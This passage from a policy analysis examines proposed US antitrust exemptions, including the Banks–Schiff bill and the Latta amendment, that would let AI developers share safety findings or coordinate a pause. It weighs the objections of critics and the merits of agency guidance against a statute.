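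That vote could not take place because the next day the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill. MeriTalk reports that the motion received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, and that debate had still not begun by early November. The full Senate therefore cannot have added the exemption during the summer. The sponsors may have persuaded the bill's managers to include it in a later package of amendments, which would make the September reports roughly true. It is unclear whether the House adopted Latta's version.

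Ten days after submitting the Senate amendment, the sponsors introduced separate bills. The Senate sent its bill to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*. The House bill began with nine cosponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*. The separate bills suggest that the sponsors were unsure of the defence bill, though they may simply have wanted a second chance.

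At the end of November, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a final defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*, published on 2 December, describes the negotiations as in their final stretch. Party leaders were reportedly considering combining the bill with one to fund the government, whose temporary funding was also due to end on 11 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most visible late attempt to add AI provisions concerned chip exports to China.

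If the exemption does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. George Whitesides, a Democrat and one of the House sponsors, co-chairs a new cross-party group on AI safety, so the proposal would at least have an advocate.

### Three versions and a request for a waiver

The three congressional texts differ in how they treat an agreement to pause. The amendments of June and July protect companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate a delay, but only the bill of 23 July expressly protects the agreement itself. A would need that bill's protection for its fourth message. Latta's amendment also gives the agencies more power, because the exemption would end if either agency determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or otherwise engaging unreasonably in anticompetitive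 acts.

Amodei asked for antitrust protection but did not publish a legal text. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes his proposal as a narrow waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety measures without being accused of collusion. American officials have no general power to grant such a waiver. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but only Congress, or a procedure Congress has created, can take away a subscriber's right to sue.

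The request later broadened. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. This is a much larger request than permission to discuss a pathogen test, even if safety is the only motive for both.

| Proposal | Would it cover A's finding? | Would it cover a joint pause? | Latest known state |
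|---|---|---|---|
| Latta amendment, 18 June | Yes | Exchanges that coordinate it, after notice to both agencies | Offered to the House defence bill; adoption not established |
| Schiff–Banks amendment, 13 July | Yes | Exchanges that coordinate it, after notice to the attorney general | Submitted; no Senate vote by early November |
| Banks–Schiff bill, 23 July | Yes | Yes, including the agreement, after notice to the Antitrust Division | In committee in late July |
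| Amodei's waiver | Probably | Depends on its terms | A request without a legal text |
| The broad exemption reported in October | Probably | Yes | Criticised by the administration on 7 October |
| Section 1706 | Not a biological finding | No | In the House-passed defence bill |

Congress could also amend the older laws. Felstead explores how American antitrust policy could allow joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources while keeping its core principles. Adding AI threats to the 2015 Act would protect the sharing of A's finding, but not an agreement to pause. Exempting safety projects from the 1984 Act's exclusions would extend that Act to cover a pause, but its only protections would be review under the rule of reason and a limit of single damages. The companies could still lose in court, given the ruling in the engineers' case.

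The Law Reform Institute, which has drafted its own exemption, supports the Banks–Schiff bill. Its president, Tim Schnabel, says developers urgently need to collaborate on national security risks, such as the copying of their models, without being deterred by legal uncertainty.

### Whether the law really stops useful exchanges

The deterrence argument is that legal risk discourages developers from sharing findings that would mostly benefit others. Suppose A's lawyers think that one briefing carries a 1% risk of a $150 million award against A. The expected cost to A is $1.5 million, before legal fees, while most of the benefit goes to B, C and the public. A cautious lawyer will advise against the briefing even if it is probably lawful, and no one will blame the lawyer if A stays silent.

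Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, published a version of this argument in support of the bill. According to the article, a firm legal basis for collaboration would reduce two problems: competitive pressure leaves developers less time to evaluate risks and build in safeguards, and their inability to act together against copying helps adversaries obtain advanced capabilities sooner.

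There is little direct evidence that antitrust law keeps AI developers from cooperating on safety. Schiff's office says legal uncertainty discourages them from working together on threat assessments, testing and safeguards. To show the danger, it cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is good evidence of large-scale copying, but it does not show that antitrust law prevented anyone from responding.

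The best example of the law deterring sharing is the American developers' exchange of information about Chinese copying. Uncertainty about antitrust guidance reportedly narrowed that exchange but did not stop it. The Frontier Model Forum spent a year on legal and technical work before its 2025 agreement, and its director later asked for clearer guidance, which suggests that the law also causes delay.

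No developer is known to have withheld a dangerous-capability finding from a rival because of antitrust law. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and both later held safety talks with Google, all without an exemption. This weakens the claim that the law prevents cooperation in general, but it is little evidence about the most sensitive findings, because a company that withheld one on legal advice would have no reason to announce it.

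Such a company might also have preferred silence for commercial reasons. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a better argument for an exemption than the claim that the law has already blocked sharing. If developers had an exemption and still shared very little, the public would know that commercial rivalry was the main obstacle.

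OpenAI says it needs no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This seems to contradict Amodei, but OpenAI and Anthropic may be describing different conversations. Existing law allows rivals to discuss a common test or an auditing standard if they are careful. A joint limit on training carries more legal risk, and OpenAI's talks reportedly did not cover one. OpenAI's position therefore supports A's first message but does not make the fourth any safer.

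OpenAI has also backed direct regulation, including a federal framework proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and is open to a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was reworking the House bill in November to expand safety incident reporting and to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. A law that required safeguards from every developer would leave competitors less to agree on among themselves.

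### Objections to an exemption

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "No to the antitrust exemption" and also opposed letting AI companies write their own regulations or collude any further, MeriTalk reports. He wants to make companies liable for harm caused by AI agents they design recklessly. He also wants prosecutors to be able to charge companies that knew their agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards.

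Liability could achieve some of what A expects from an agreement. In the invented game, strong evidence leads a developer to pause alone if it bears the full loss from an accident, but not if the public bears half. Making companies pay for more of the harm would therefore make some pauses possible without communication between competitors.

But the threat of damages would be weakest for the worst disasters, because victims' losses after an epidemic could far exceed what any developer could pay. When the evidence is mixed, liability alone might not give each developer enough confidence that the other will pause. Hawley's plan also concerns what AI agents do, so it is unclear whether it would cover a case in which a person used a chatbot's advice to grow a pathogen.

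The Trump administration objects that the companies want to protect their lead. The phrase "moat-digging" in Koenig's headline refers to the barriers that keep competitors away from a profitable business. PYMNTS, citing The Hill, reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies wondered whether Amodei's waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

The objection is stronger against common standards than against a pause. Three leading developers could write a standard that was expensive for a small company to meet, especially if they also advised the government on its rules. A pause that bound only those three would give an outsider time to catch up, but it would still spare them the cost of racing each other while they continued to sell their existing models. If the pause included all the likely challengers, the three leaders would not have to worry about an outsider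 catching up either.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". They do not oppose all safety talks, and propose a way to structure them until Washington provides better leadership. Their charge is difficult to prove. Critics can point to OpenAI's statement that it needs no waiver, since OpenAI is one of the companies that would benefit from one. But subscribers had already filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, so the companies could have an innocent reason to want protection.

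The bill addresses only some of these objections. It puts the burden of proof on the companies and lets the attorney general go to court. But it does not require a joint pause to be public, open to smaller developers, limited in time or examined by an official before it begins. The Defense Production Act sets stricter conditions for a similar defence, including government supervision and a finding that nothing less restrictive would work. Adding some of these conditions to the bill would make it harder to organise a cartel in the name of safety, but it would also slow down an urgent pause.

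### Guidance or a statute

Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. The Chamber had asked them about AI companies that agree to slow down or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It published only a selection of the answers and did not say how many experts took part, so the answers are useful for their arguments but don't show what antitrust experts in general think.

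Several experts distrusted Congress. One thought a one-size-fits-all statute was unlikely to be coherent or good for competition. Another feared that technological change would soon make the statute obsolete and that short-term politics would shape it. Guidance is easier to amend or withdraw. At least two recommended business review letters, and one stressed that the Department would have to answer promptly. Another expert rejected both an exemption and reliance on the companies, and preferred regulation in advance, arguing that major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one was willing to accept an exemption for explicit coordination because they feared a slippery slope without one.

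Guidance would suit A's first message well. The agencies could say which parts of a test result they consider sensitive, or when one developer may give another its test questions. They could issue the guidance within months and revise it as the tests changed.

But the ease of withdrawing guidance is also its main weakness, as companies learned when the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines. Guidance also would not bind private plaintiffs. A judge might find the agencies' reasoning persuasive, but a developer that fully followed their advice could still spend years in court. An expert's proposal to reassure companies through a review letter does not solve that problem.

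Congress could solve much of the problem for A's finding without permitting a joint pause by exempting only the exchange of information about dangerous capabilities, and excluding training plans and release dates from the exemption. The Banks–Schiff bill and both amendments would instead protect coordinated delay as well as that exchange.
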